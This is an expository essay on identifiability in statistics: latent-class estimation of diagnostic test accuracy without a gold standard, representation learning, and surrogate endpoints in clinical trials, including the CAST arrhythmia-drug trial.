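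A Bayesian agent learns the ends of the range and keeps its prior in between. In *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, Liao and Simoni (2013) explain that prior information affects which values inside the identified set (the values that fit the data) seem more likely, but not the set's boundary. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, Tamer and Walker (2026) prove for a broad class of economic models that beliefs about the set converge on the truth. Their method also gives a warning when the assumptions are detectably wrong, because the identified set is then empty.

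### Medical tests without a gold standard

Physicians call a test a gold standard if they treat its result as the truth. For many conditions no such test exists, or the only one is too expensive or dangerous to use widely. Researchers then give several imperfect tests to the same people and try to estimate every test's accuracy at once. They use latent-class models, so called because the hidden variable is the class each person belongs to, such as "ill" or "healthy".

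The usual assumption is *conditional independence*, which means that among ill people one test's mistakes are unrelated to another's, and likewise among healthy people. Any tendency of the tests to agree must then come from the illness. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible pairs of results, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data supply three free numbers. Under conditional independence there are five unknowns, namely the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence in the town.

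| Design | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 1 | 3 |
| Two tests | 3 | 5 |
| Three tests | 7 | 7 |
| Two tests in two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Four tests | 15 | 9 |

A second test would already separate the three hypotheses about the town from the previous section. If the tests are perfect, both come back positive for 30% of people. If they are 90% accurate the figure is 21%, and if nobody is ill it is 9%. But other hypotheses remain. Suppose that 21% of people test positive on both tests and that all the tests are equally accurate:

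| Hypothesis | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | One given test positive | Two given tests positive | All three positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false alarms | 43% | 70% | 100% | 30% | 21% | 14.7% |
| Errors of both kinds | 25% | 90% | 90% | 30% | 21% | 18.3% |
| No missed cases | 20% | 100% | 87% | 30% | 21% | 19.8% |

Two tests could not distinguish these hypotheses, no matter how many residents took them. With a third test, a few thousand residents would be enough to distinguish at least the first hypothesis from the other two.

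Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, worked out how three tests determine the answer. Write π for the prevalence and *J* for a test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect test. The covariance of two tests is the rate at which both are positive minus the rate one would expect if they were unrelated. Conditional independence implies that:

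covariance of tests 1 and 2 = π(1 − π) × *J*₁ × *J*₂

There are three such equations, one for each pair of tests, and they contain four unknowns. The remaining equation comes from all three tests together. Let *T* be the average of the product (*Y*₁ − *p*₁)(*Y*₂ − *p*₂)(*Y*₃ − *p*₃), where *Y* is 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one, and *p* is the test's rate of positives. Then:

*T* = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) × *J*₁ × *J*₂ × *J*₃

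Dividing *T* by the square root of the product of the three covariances makes every *J* cancel, provided the tests are better than chance. The result, *V*, depends on the prevalence alone:

*V* = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π)), so π = ½ ± √(¼ − 1/(4 + *V*²))

If the tests are 90% accurate and 25% of people are ill, each covariance is 0.12 and *T* is 0.048. *V* is then about 1.155, and the formula gives a prevalence of 25% or 75%. The 75% answer is the label swap, in which every test is wrong 90% of the time. Assuming the tests are better than chance rules it out. Once the prevalence is known, the covariances give each *J*, and the rates of positive results then give each sensitivity and specificity.

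Pepe and Janes wrote that they had no intuitive explanation for why the prevalence depends only on *V*. One explanation is that (1 − 2π)/√(π(1 − π)) is the skewness of the hidden variable, a standard measure of how lopsided a distribution is. A yes-or-no variable becomes more lopsided as "yes" becomes rarer, and three tests with unrelated errors let a statistician measure this skewness without seeing the variable.

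### A second population instead of a third test

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if researchers use them in two populations with different prevalences. The populations might be men and women, or two age groups. Each population gives three free frequencies, so there are six in total. If the tests have the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns, namely four error rates and two prevalences.

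Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from the Missouri State Sanatorium. The calculated prevalence was 2.7% in the district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and the calculated false-negative rates were 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine. Other researchers had found false-negative rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively, in 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture.

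This close match supports the estimates for people who have tuberculosis, but it does not test the false-positive rates. Hui and Walter wrote that it should be reasonable to assume independent errors when tests have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But both of their tests look for a skin reaction to the same bacterium, and people can have that reaction without being ill. The assumption of equal error rates is also open to doubt, since advanced cases in a sanatorium may be easier to detect than early cases in a school district. With six equations for six unknowns, no frequencies are left to check either assumption.

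### Why counting is not enough

In the Hui–Walter method, having six observed frequencies for six unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. If the two populations have the same prevalence, the three frequencies from the second repeat those from the first, so infinitely many solutions fit.

In 1974, Goodman found a less obvious failure, which Allman and colleagues describe, in a model with four yes-or-no tests and three hidden classes, such as healthy, mildly ill and severely ill. The model has 14 unknowns and the data provide 15 free frequencies, which seems like more than enough. But the frequencies that the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so there is at least one way to change the unknowns together without changing the frequencies. Jones, Johnson and colleagues wrote in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing* (2010) that people still commonly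 believed that having enough frequencies made a model identifiable.

A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal gives a condition that is sufficient. For each of three tests, make a table with one row per hidden class and one column per result, filled with the probabilities of each result in each class. The table's *Kruskal rank* is the largest number *k* such that every set of *k* rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If there are *r* classes and the three ranks satisfy

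*k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃ ≥ 2*r* + 2,

the frequencies determine all the unknowns, up to a swap of labels. For two classes the ranks must add up to 6. A yes-or-no test has rank 2 if ill and healthy people test positive at different rates, and rank 1 if they test positive at the same rate. Three informative tests therefore meet the condition exactly. If one of them is no better than a coin toss the sum is 5, and the researchers are back to having two tests.

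Allman and colleagues extended this to larger numbers of tests by dividing them into three groups and treating each group as one test with more possible results. For example, five yes-or-no tests can form groups of two, two and one. With three hidden classes, the ranks are then normally 3, 3 and 2, which add up to the required 8. They proved that, in general, 2⌈log₂ *r*⌉ + 1 yes-or-no tests are enough for *r* classes, where the brackets mean rounding up. Two classes therefore need three tests by this formula, three or four classes need five, and five to eight classes need seven.

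These models are not strictly identifiable, because there are always special settings where identification fails, such as when one test is no better than a coin toss. Allman and colleagues proved that the models are *generically identifiable*, which means that these bad settings have zero volume among all possible settings, like a line on a sheet of paper. Someone who picked the error rates at random would have zero probability of hitting one. This explains why researchers had used such models for decades without trouble despite a proof that they were not identifiable. In practice, estimates are also unreliable near a bad setting. If a third test is only slightly better than chance, its covariances with the others are tiny, and small sampling errors in them produce large errors in the estimated prevalence. The theorem also assumes that the number of classes is known, and Allman and colleagues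 leave open how to find it.

The same approach covers a single instrument used repeatedly. In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state changes from one time step to the next and produces one observation at each step. Given the state at some moment, the observations before, during and after it are independent, so they can serve as the three tests. If a patient has a condition that comes and goes and takes a yes-or-no test every day, the joint frequencies of three successive results generically determine the test's error rates and the chances of falling ill and recovering. This assumes that the test's errors are independent from day to day given the patient's true condition, which would not hold if a patient had a permanent trait that causes false positives.

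Human judges can take the place of tests too. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates from their judgements of the same cases, without using the true answer for any case. It uses the EM algorithm, which starts with guesses for the unknowns and alternates between two steps. Pepe and Janes explain these steps for medical tests. The first calculates each person's probability of being ill from the current guesses. The second recalculates the prevalence as the average of these probabilities, and each test's sensitivity as its share of positive results, with each person weighted by their probability of being ill. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

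### Knowing the error rates without knowing the patient

Even if the data determine every unknown in the model, they may leave one person's condition uncertain. For example, suppose 25% of people in a town are ill, and each person takes three independent tests that are each 90% accurate. The probability that someone is ill and tests positive all three times is 0.25 × 0.9³ = 0.18225, and the probability that someone is healthy and tests positive all three times is 0.75 × 0.1³ = 0.00075.

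| Positive results | Share of people | Chance of illness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.3% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 75% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| 0 | 54.7% | 0.05% |

For the 8.1% of people with exactly two positive results, the chance of illness is 75%. Testing another million residents would establish that figure very precisely, but it would not show whether a particular person is ill. Only more evidence about that person, such as a fourth test, could do so.

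This uncertainty is much easier to plan for than the uncertainty a single test leaves. A physician who treats people with two positive results will be right three times out of four. After a single test of unknown accuracy, she might have the same estimate of 75%, but the true rate for the whole group could be 0% or 100%.

### Tests that share a source of error

Everything so far depends on the assumption that the tests agree only because of the illness. Suppose instead that all three tests detect an antibody that 25% of the town has, each with 90% accuracy and independent errors. The calculation will correctly return these figures, and the model will fit the data perfectly. But if 40% of the people with the antibody have already recovered, only 15% of the town is ill, and someone with three positive results has about a 60% chance of being ill, not 99.6%. More antibody tests would give a more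 precise estimate of who has the antibody, but they wouldn't show which of those people have recovered. The method recovers whatever the tests have in common, and the researcher has to supply the claim that this is the illness.

Pepe and Janes checked the three-test model against real data. Researchers had given 666 people three hearing tests and a gold-standard measurement. Pepe and Janes fitted the model without the gold-standard measurements, then compared its results with them.

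| Quantity | Estimate from the three tests | Value from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of hearing impairment | 54% | 42% |
| Sensitivity of the three tests | 84%, 76%, 90% | 66%, 63%, 75% |
| False-positive rate of the three tests | 13%, 13%, 31% | 40%, 36%, 54% |
| Chance of impairment after three positives | 99% | 63% |
| Chance of impairment after three negatives | 1% | 23% |

The tests tended to be wrong about the same people, but the model treated their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Its largest error was for people who were positive on the first and third tests and negative on the second. It estimated that they had an 86% chance of impairment, but only 37% of them were impaired. The test results alone did not reveal the problem, because the model had seven unknowns to fit seven frequencies and so reproduced the count for every combination of results exactly.

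Data from three tests can sometimes refute the assumption that the tests' errors are independent, but can never confirm it. Pepe and Janes say that the assumption cannot be checked at all with three tests, which is slightly too strong. *Implicit inequality constraints in a binary tree model* (Zwiernik and Smith, 2011) studies the inequalities that a model with independent errors implies. One of them is that the product of the three covariances cannot be negative. If test A tends to agree with B, and B with C, while A and C tend to disagree, then no single yes-or-no condition with independent errors could have produced the results. The hearing data satisfy all the inequalities, since the model fits them with valid probabilities, yet the assumption was false.

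Four tests leave six spare frequencies for checking the model's assumptions, but a check that detects a problem can still misidentify its source. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests, two of which made related errors in ill people, and fitted the model that assumes independence. Standard checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of cases but identified the correct pair of tests in only 10% to 12%. In 50% to 65% of cases, they pointed to the other pair, whose errors were independent.

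This odd result probably arose because the model counted the first pair's shared errors as part of the disease. The tests in the second pair, which tracked the real disease, would then seem to agree more than they should. This would fit Okkaoglu and colleagues' finding that the checks worked better when the second pair was much more accurate than the first. The model also tended to overestimate the sensitivity of the tests with related errors, by a median of about 9 percentage points and in some cases by 40.

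Models can allow for related errors, but someone has to specify which tests they affect. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues tested this approach in simulations based on real studies (*Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, 2026). The model improved substantially when they gave it the correct list of related pairs, though its performance still varied. Without the list, they allowed for every pair and used priors that favour small effects. This worked reasonably well if errors were related only among the ill or only among the healthy, but the calculations often failed to converge in more complicated cases.

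The list usually has to come from knowledge of how the tests work. For instance, two antibody tests for the same parasite are both likely to miss a patient who produces few antibodies. In their 2005 working paper, Pepe and Janes strongly advised against using latent-class models with only three tests. In the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they softened this advice and asked researchers to justify their assumptions with a clear definition of the disease and biological knowledge of the tests.

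### Hidden variables learned from raw data

In the medical examples, researchers decide in advance what the hidden variable is and which observations depend on it. In representation learning, researchers try to avoid making these decisions. They train a program, usually a neural network, to turn raw data such as the pixels of an image into a small number of variables, hoping that these match the real causes of the data, such as the position and colour of each object.

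Independent component analysis is an older version of the problem. Two microphones in a room each record a different mixture of two people's voices, and the task is to recover the voices. If each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, and the voices are statistically independent, they can be recovered up to order and volume as long as at most one of them is normally distributed. Two normally distributed signals would have the same rotation symmetry as the pupils' verbal and mathematical abilities.

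If the mixing can be any nonlinear function, independence is not enough to identify the hidden variables. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that such problems always have infinitely many solutions. Applied to people's heights and weights, their construction replaces each height with its percentile, and each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The two new variables are independent, and together they determine the original height and weight. Starting with weight instead gives a different pair of independent variables that works equally well. The construction works for any continuous data, so such data can never refute the claim that some independent variables produced them, and the claim doesn't help to find the right ones.

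Twenty years later, Francesco Locatello and colleagues applied a similar argument to neural networks meant to separate the causes of images. They proved that if a model has two or more independent hidden variables, infinitely many alternative sets of variables have the same distribution and produce exactly the same data, even though each variable in them mixes all the original ones. They also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven data sets. The random starting values and tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without labels that gave the true causes. Their theorem rules out learning the causes from the data's distribution alone, but not with further assumptions or other kinds of data.

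### What extra assumptions buy

Most researchers first settle for a weaker goal than exact recovery. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which each learned variable *Z*ⱼ is an invertible function of one true variable *Z**:

*Z*ⱼ = ψⱼ(*Z**_π(*j*)), where π is a reordering (here π is not the prevalence)

A program that met this definition might have a variable that tracked only a room's temperature, on an unknown scale that might run backwards. An agent whose goal was to keep the room above 18 degrees would still need to find where 18 falls on that scale, which it could do with a few thermometer readings. Matching hidden variables between two world models raises the same difficulty. In a weaker version of the definition, the program recovers only blocks of variables, so it might separate everything about the room from everything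 about the weather without separating the room's temperature from its humidity.

One way to get this far is to use an *auxiliary variable*, something observed alongside the data, such as a date, a label or the data's source, that changes the distribution of the hidden variables. It works for the same reason as Hui and Walter's second population. Suppose a second school gives the same exams, but the variance of verbal ability there is 4 instead of 1. Verbal and mathematical ability are still independent, but general ability and the leaning towards words, which were independent in the first school, now have a correlation of 0.6. Of all the rotated pairs, only verbal and mathematical ability are independent in both schools, apart from changes of order and sign.

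This identifies the right abilities only if verbal and mathematical ability really are independent in both schools and affect marks in the same way. Testing that assumption requires a third school, because there is always some pair of factors that is independent in two schools, but usually none that is independent in all three unless the assumption is true. Nonlinear versions need many more groups. A 2020 theorem by Khemakhem and colleagues requires *nk* + 1 sufficiently different values of the auxiliary variable, where *n* is the number of hidden variables and *k* is the number of features of each one's distribution that change. For example, ten hidden variables whose means and variances both change would need 21 values.

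Changes over time can also supply the missing information, as in hidden Markov models. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) lists known routes to identifiability in nonlinear models, including time structure, auxiliary information, and *mechanism sparsity*, the assumption that each hidden variable directly affects only a few others.

Methods for causal representation learning try to recover hidden variables that influence one another, so they cannot assume independence. Their most powerful tool is intervention. A *perfect* intervention on a variable cuts it off from its usual causes, as a thermostat does when it holds a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews several results from 2023. Squires and colleagues proved that if the hidden variables affect one another linearly and the observations are a linear mixture of them, one perfect intervention on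 each hidden variable is enough to identify both the causal model and the mixture. In the worst case, fewer are not enough. Buchholz and colleagues allowed nonlinear mixtures but kept the hidden relationships linear with normally distributed noise, and von Kügelgen and colleagues also dropped the assumptions of linear relationships and normal noise.

In the last two results, the researcher does not need to know which hidden variable each intervention affected. But Buchholz and colleagues assume that each intervention affected only one, which is hard to guarantee when the variables are hidden. If a program learns about a room only from experiments with a lamp that always changes brightness and temperature together, it may treat the two as a single variable. An engineer who knows how the lamp works could spot the mistake, but it might not be detectable from the images.

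Some recent work avoids interventions by assuming more about the observations. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives conditions for strict identifiability, up to an equivalence such as relabelling, when hidden causes take a limited number of values. One condition amounts to each hidden cause having at least two observed items that depend on it alone. According to the paper, this is less demanding than it sounds when there are many observed items, as is usual in machine learning. Relying on the condition still means assuming that such items exist, much as the medical models require tests that respond to one disease.

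The results also differ in what they recover. *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry* (2026) distinguishes between identifying the causal graph (which hidden variables influence which), the hidden variables themselves, and the function that turns them into observations. It notes that a program can recover a valid graph even if its variables do not match the true ones. Such a graph might show that one hidden variable drives another without giving the value of either in a given case, and an agent with a goal about one of them needs that variable's value. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) says that exact values typically cannot be recovered in representation learning, and that researchers usually aim for an identified set or for recovery up to some equivalence.

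All these theorems assume unlimited data and a program that fits the data perfectly. Researchers test real programs by scoring, from 0 to 1, how closely the learned variables match the true ones. *Who Guards the Guardians?* reports that every such score it examined gives misleading results in at least one common setting. Computing a score also requires the true values of the hidden variables, so researchers can do it with simulated or labelled data but not when nobody can observe those variables.

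## Substitute outcomes in medicine

A *surrogate endpoint* is a proxy that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as how long they live or how well they feel. Common examples are blood pressure, bone density and tumour size. Medicine has an unusually long record of checking such proxies against the outcomes they replace. For example, a trial of a blood-pressure drug may be too short to show whether the drug prevents strokes, but a longer trial can count them.

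Researchers use surrogates mainly for practical reasons. Prentice (1989) explains in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* that they allow shorter and smaller trials, and that measuring the true outcome can be invasive, uncomfortable or expensive. Suppose a heart drug would raise the share of patients with a regular heartbeat from 20% to 80% and reduce the death rate from 9% to 6%. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial would need about a dozen patients per group to detect the change in heartbeat and about 1,200 per group to detect the change in deaths.

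### What would justify a surrogate

Prentice, a biostatistician, proposed a strict definition. A surrogate is a measurement for which a test of "the treatment has no effect on this" is also a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on the true outcome". To make this usable, he required that the treatment and the outcome be independent once the surrogate is known. If *A* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome, then:

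P(*Y* | *S*, *A*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

In words, if two patients have the same surrogate history, their risk of dying must be the same whichever treatment they received. The overall risk under a treatment is then:

P(*Y* | *A*) = Σ P(*Y* | *S* = *s*) × P(*S* = *s* | *A*), summed over *s*

The treatment appears only in the last factor, so it can affect the outcome only by changing the surrogate. Prentice also required the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome, and he excluded cases in which a treatment's effects on the surrogate cancel out exactly. Even then, the criterion shows only whether the treatment affects the outcome, not by how much.

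Prentice's criterion is hard to meet. For tumour shrinkage to stand in for survival, the treatments in a trial must not differ in any life-threatening side effect, because a side effect can kill without changing the tumour. Prentice also discusses breast screening trials that would count advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without an advanced cancer had almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that women with one died at the same rate whether or not they had attended screening.

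Whether a surrogate meets the criterion also depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might substitute for heart disease when researchers compare blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare cholesterol drugs.

Even if a substitute outcome correlates strongly with survival, a treatment that improves it may not save lives. Suppose that 20% of patients have a regular heartbeat after a heart attack and 5% of them die within a year, while 10% of the others die. Overall mortality is 9%. If the same death rates held under treatment, a drug that gives 80% of patients a regular heartbeat would reduce mortality to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%. But if the irregular beats are harmless, and scarred heart muscle causes both the beats and the deaths, the drug corrects the heartbeat without healing the scars, and mortality stays at 9%.

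The criterion fails in this case. Among patients with a regular heartbeat, 8.75% of those treated die, compared with 5% of those untreated, because the treated group now includes many people with scarred hearts. But to find this out, researchers would have to count deaths among people taking the drug, which they hoped to avoid. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that Prentice's criteria are not straightforward to verify. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the statistical model behind the criteria ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, so meeting them does not prove causation.

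*On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* criticizes the criterion itself because it leads to a strange result. Earlier researchers had used it to calculate that a breast cancer trial would give nearly three times as much information about mortality if it recorded predictors of death instead of deaths. The paper accepts that the calculation is technically correct, because if treatment affects death only through the predictors, the deaths themselves add only chance variation. But the extra information then comes from assuming that treatment has no other effect on death, which is one of the things a trial ought to test.

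### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In June 1987 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began enrolling patients in a trial of drugs that suppress arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, sets out the reasoning. Between 8% and 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died in the following year. About half of these deaths were sudden, presumably because of an arrhythmia. Patients whose hearts often produced extra beats were at higher risk. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so they might also prevent the deaths.

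There was little direct evidence for that last step. Only beta-blockers had reduced mortality in such patients, and they act on the heart in several other ways. Trials of other drugs had found no significant benefit, but most were small and did not select patients with frequent extra beats. A pilot study of 500 patients gave encouraging results but was too small to measure an effect on deaths.

The full trial tested three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, in patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. The patients first took the drugs openly, to see whether one of them would suppress the extra beats on a portable heart monitor. By 30 March 1989, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and a drug had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them (75%). The investigators randomly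 assigned these 1,727 to continue with a drug or switch to a placebo, and neither the patients nor their physicians knew which they were taking. Of these patients, 1,455 were in the comparison of encainide and flecainide with placebo, and the other 272 were in the comparison of moricizine with placebo.

After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were as follows.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
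|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The trial's safety board reviewed the data on 11 April 1989 and was surprised by the results (Maloney 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). The investigators stopped both drugs that month because of the excess deaths. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died (NEJM Journal Watch).

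The investigators continued with moricizine and changed the rules to enrol patients at higher risk. They stopped that part early too, in August 1991. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they did so because too many patients had died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug, and because it had little chance of improving long-term survival.

The drugs had worked as judged by the surrogate. Patients could enter the randomized phase only if their extra beats had been suppressed, so every patient who later died while taking encainide or flecainide had first shown the response physicians hoped for. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems gave no warning either, since they were about equally common in the two groups.

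Experience outside the trial had not revealed the danger. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already approved encainide and flecainide for patients with more serious or troublesome arrhythmias, and Maloney cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 people were taking them. According to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), the drug companies' data on more than 3,000 patients showed no sign of this effect.

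Physicians could easily have missed the drug's harm. They expected 8% to 15% of their patients to die within a year of a heart attack, so a death rate of 7.7% over ten months would not have looked unusual. They could see which patients died, but not how many of them would have lived without the drug. Finding that number required comparing the death rate of treated patients with that of similar untreated patients.

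The surrogate could also understate a drug's benefit. Maloney points out that beta-blockers improve survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to the extra beats. Ranking drugs by how well they suppressed those beats could therefore have placed a drug that killed patients above one that improved survival.

### The surrogate paradox in numbers

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) uses the term *surrogate paradox* for cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate is good for patients, yet the treatment harms them. The paper shows that this can occur even when a surrogate meets several of the formal criteria proposed by statisticians.

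The simplest cause is a direct harm that does not act through the surrogate. In a variant of the earlier example with the same figures, regular heartbeats do protect patients. The drug again raises the share of patients with suppressed arrhythmia from 20% to 80%, but it also adds 6 percentage points to every patient's risk of death.

| | Arrhythmia suppressed | Deaths if suppressed | Deaths if not | Deaths overall |
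|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 20% | 5% | 10% | 9% |
| Drug, as forecast from the surrogate | 80% | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Drug, in fact | 80% | 11% | 16% | 12% |

The drug is forecast to reduce deaths by a third, but it increases them by a third. Its benefit through the surrogate is 3 percentage points, so the drug is harmful overall if it does more direct harm than that.

A physician who followed only treated patients would see 11% die among those whose arrhythmia the drug suppressed and 16% among those whose arrhythmia persisted. This gap of 5 percentage points is the same as in untreated patients, so the surrogate would seem to work as well as ever. The physician could not detect the 6 extra percentage points of mortality by following more treated patients, only by comparing them with patients who did not take the drug.

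The paradox can occur even when a drug does no direct harm, because averages can hide which patients it helps. Suppose extra beats are harmless for 80% of patients but dangerous for the other 20%, whose risk of death falls by 20 percentage points if the beats stop. On average, suppression reduces the risk by 4 points. Now suppose a drug stops the beats in half of the first group but starts them in a quarter of the second. The share of patients with suppressed arrhythmia rises by 35 percentage points (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 25), but overall mortality rises by 1 point because the drug has given dangerous beats to 5% of all patients.

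### Which conditions researchers can check

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox. Let higher values of *S* and *Y* be better, and let the superscripts 1 and 0 mean "with the treatment" and "without it".

1. Within each group, patients with a better surrogate tend to have a better outcome. Formally, P(*Yᵃ* > *y* | *Sᵃ* = *s*) increases with *s*, where *a* is 1 or 0.
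2. The treatment does not worsen the surrogate anywhere in its range: P(*S*¹ > *s*) ≥ P(*S*⁰ > *s*) for every *s*.
3. Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones: P(*Y*¹ > *y* | *S*¹ = *s*) ≥ P(*Y*⁰ > *y* | *S*⁰ = *s*) for every *s*.

The argument takes two steps. In the example, 91% of untreated patients survive. The first step gives these patients the treated group's surrogate values but keeps the untreated group's survival rate at each surrogate value, which raises survival to 94%. Under conditions 1 and 2, this step never lowers survival. The second step switches to the treated group's survival rate at each surrogate value. Under condition 3, this step doesn't lower survival either, but the drug in the example violates that condition, and survival falls to 88%.

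Researchers can check condition 2 in any randomized trial that measures the surrogate. For the argument above, condition 1 has to hold only among untreated patients, so older studies that recorded both the surrogate and the outcome can support it. Checking condition 3 requires outcome data from people taking the drug in question. If the drug is new and its trial measured only the surrogate, researchers have to assume that condition 3 holds for the drug's other effects.

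*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that involve only observed data and presents this as an advance over earlier, untestable conditions. Testing the new conditions helps only when someone has recorded outcomes under the treatment.

Another approach is to ask how wrong the assumption would have to be before it mattered. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) considers an old study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new one that measured only the surrogate. It estimates the treatment's effect on the outcome under many possible links between surrogate and outcome, each differing from the link in the old study by a controlled amount, rather than assuming that the link is the same in both studies. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) does something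 similar with data from several earlier studies.

In the heart example, an analyst might consider every direct harm between 0 and 6 percentage points equally likely. The drug would then have a 50% chance of raising mortality. That figure depends on the range the analyst chose, and collecting more heart recordings in the new trial would not change it. The physicians who disagreed about an unvalidated test were in the same situation.

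### Validation across many trials

When researchers have many completed trials, they can examine a surrogate at two levels. *Individual-level association* is the extent to which patients with better surrogate values also have better outcomes. *Trial-level association* is the extent to which trials where the treatment improved the surrogate more also showed more improvement in the outcome. A regulator judging a new drug mainly needs trial-level association. In the heart example, the individual-level association is equally strong with and without the drug, even though the drug kills people. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level*, which grades the evidence for surrogates in colorectal cancer, awards up to 8 points for trial-level association and at most 2 for individual-level association.

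Cancer researchers usually express treatment effects as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.8 for death means that, at any given time, treated patients die at 80% of the rate of the comparison group. The surrogate is often *progression-free survival*, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Researchers plot each trial as a point, with the hazard ratio for progression on one axis and the hazard ratio for death on the other. The correlation *R* measures how closely the points follow a line, and *R*² is the share of the variation in survival effects that the line accounts for.

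*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes the thresholds that the German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care has set for judging surrogates. A surrogate is highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for *R* is at least 0.85, invalid if the upper end is at most 0.70, and uncertain otherwise.

Two recent analyses show how hard it is for a substitute outcome to leave the middle category. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* covers treatments aimed at individual tumours in patients whose cancer has spread to only a few places. *Heterogeneity of progression-free survival surrogacy by sex in randomized trials testing immunotherapy* covers lung cancer drugs that remove natural limits on the immune response. The lung cancer figures below are square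 roots of the *R*² values in the second paper.

| Setting | Trials | *R* | 95% interval | German category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer with few metastases | 18 | 0.80 | 0.64–0.91 | Uncertain |
| Lung cancer immunotherapy, all patients | 20 | 0.83 | 0.58–0.94 | Uncertain |
| Lung cancer immunotherapy, men | 20 | 0.88 | 0.75–0.94 | Uncertain |
| Lung cancer immunotherapy, women | 20 | 0.56 | 0.17–0.79 | Uncertain |

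The intervals are wide because the graph has only 18 or 20 points. The apparent difference between men and women is large enough to matter for treatment, but their intervals overlap slightly, and the trials included fewer than half as many women as men. Some of the correlation also arises simply because deaths count as events in both measures.

Some analysts calculate a *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a survival benefit. In the trials of cancer with few metastases, the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.79 for progression. It was much stricter in some subgroups, at 0.54 in the three trials that allowed up to four metastases.

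All such forecasts assume that the next drug will resemble the ones on the graph. A regulator can't confirm this from the graph, since a drug with a dangerous new side effect would lie far from the line and nobody would know until the deaths were counted. The German review therefore recommends validating surrogates separately for each class of drug and each stage of treatment.

### How well surrogates have predicted what patients care about

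In 2015, Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed trial-level studies of surrogate endpoints in cancer. Most of the studies had found little correlation between the surrogates and survival, according to Healio's *Surrogate endpoints may not predict OS in oncology clinical trials* (2015).

Newer surveys are not much more encouraging. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* examined 67 trials that supported two decades of approvals. Of the 28 trials that used a surrogate as their main outcome, 11 found longer survival, and the difference was statistically significant in 7. Only 5 found better quality of life, though another 7 did not measure it. The German review cites a study in which only 14% of cancer drugs approved on the basis of surrogates were later shown to improve survival.

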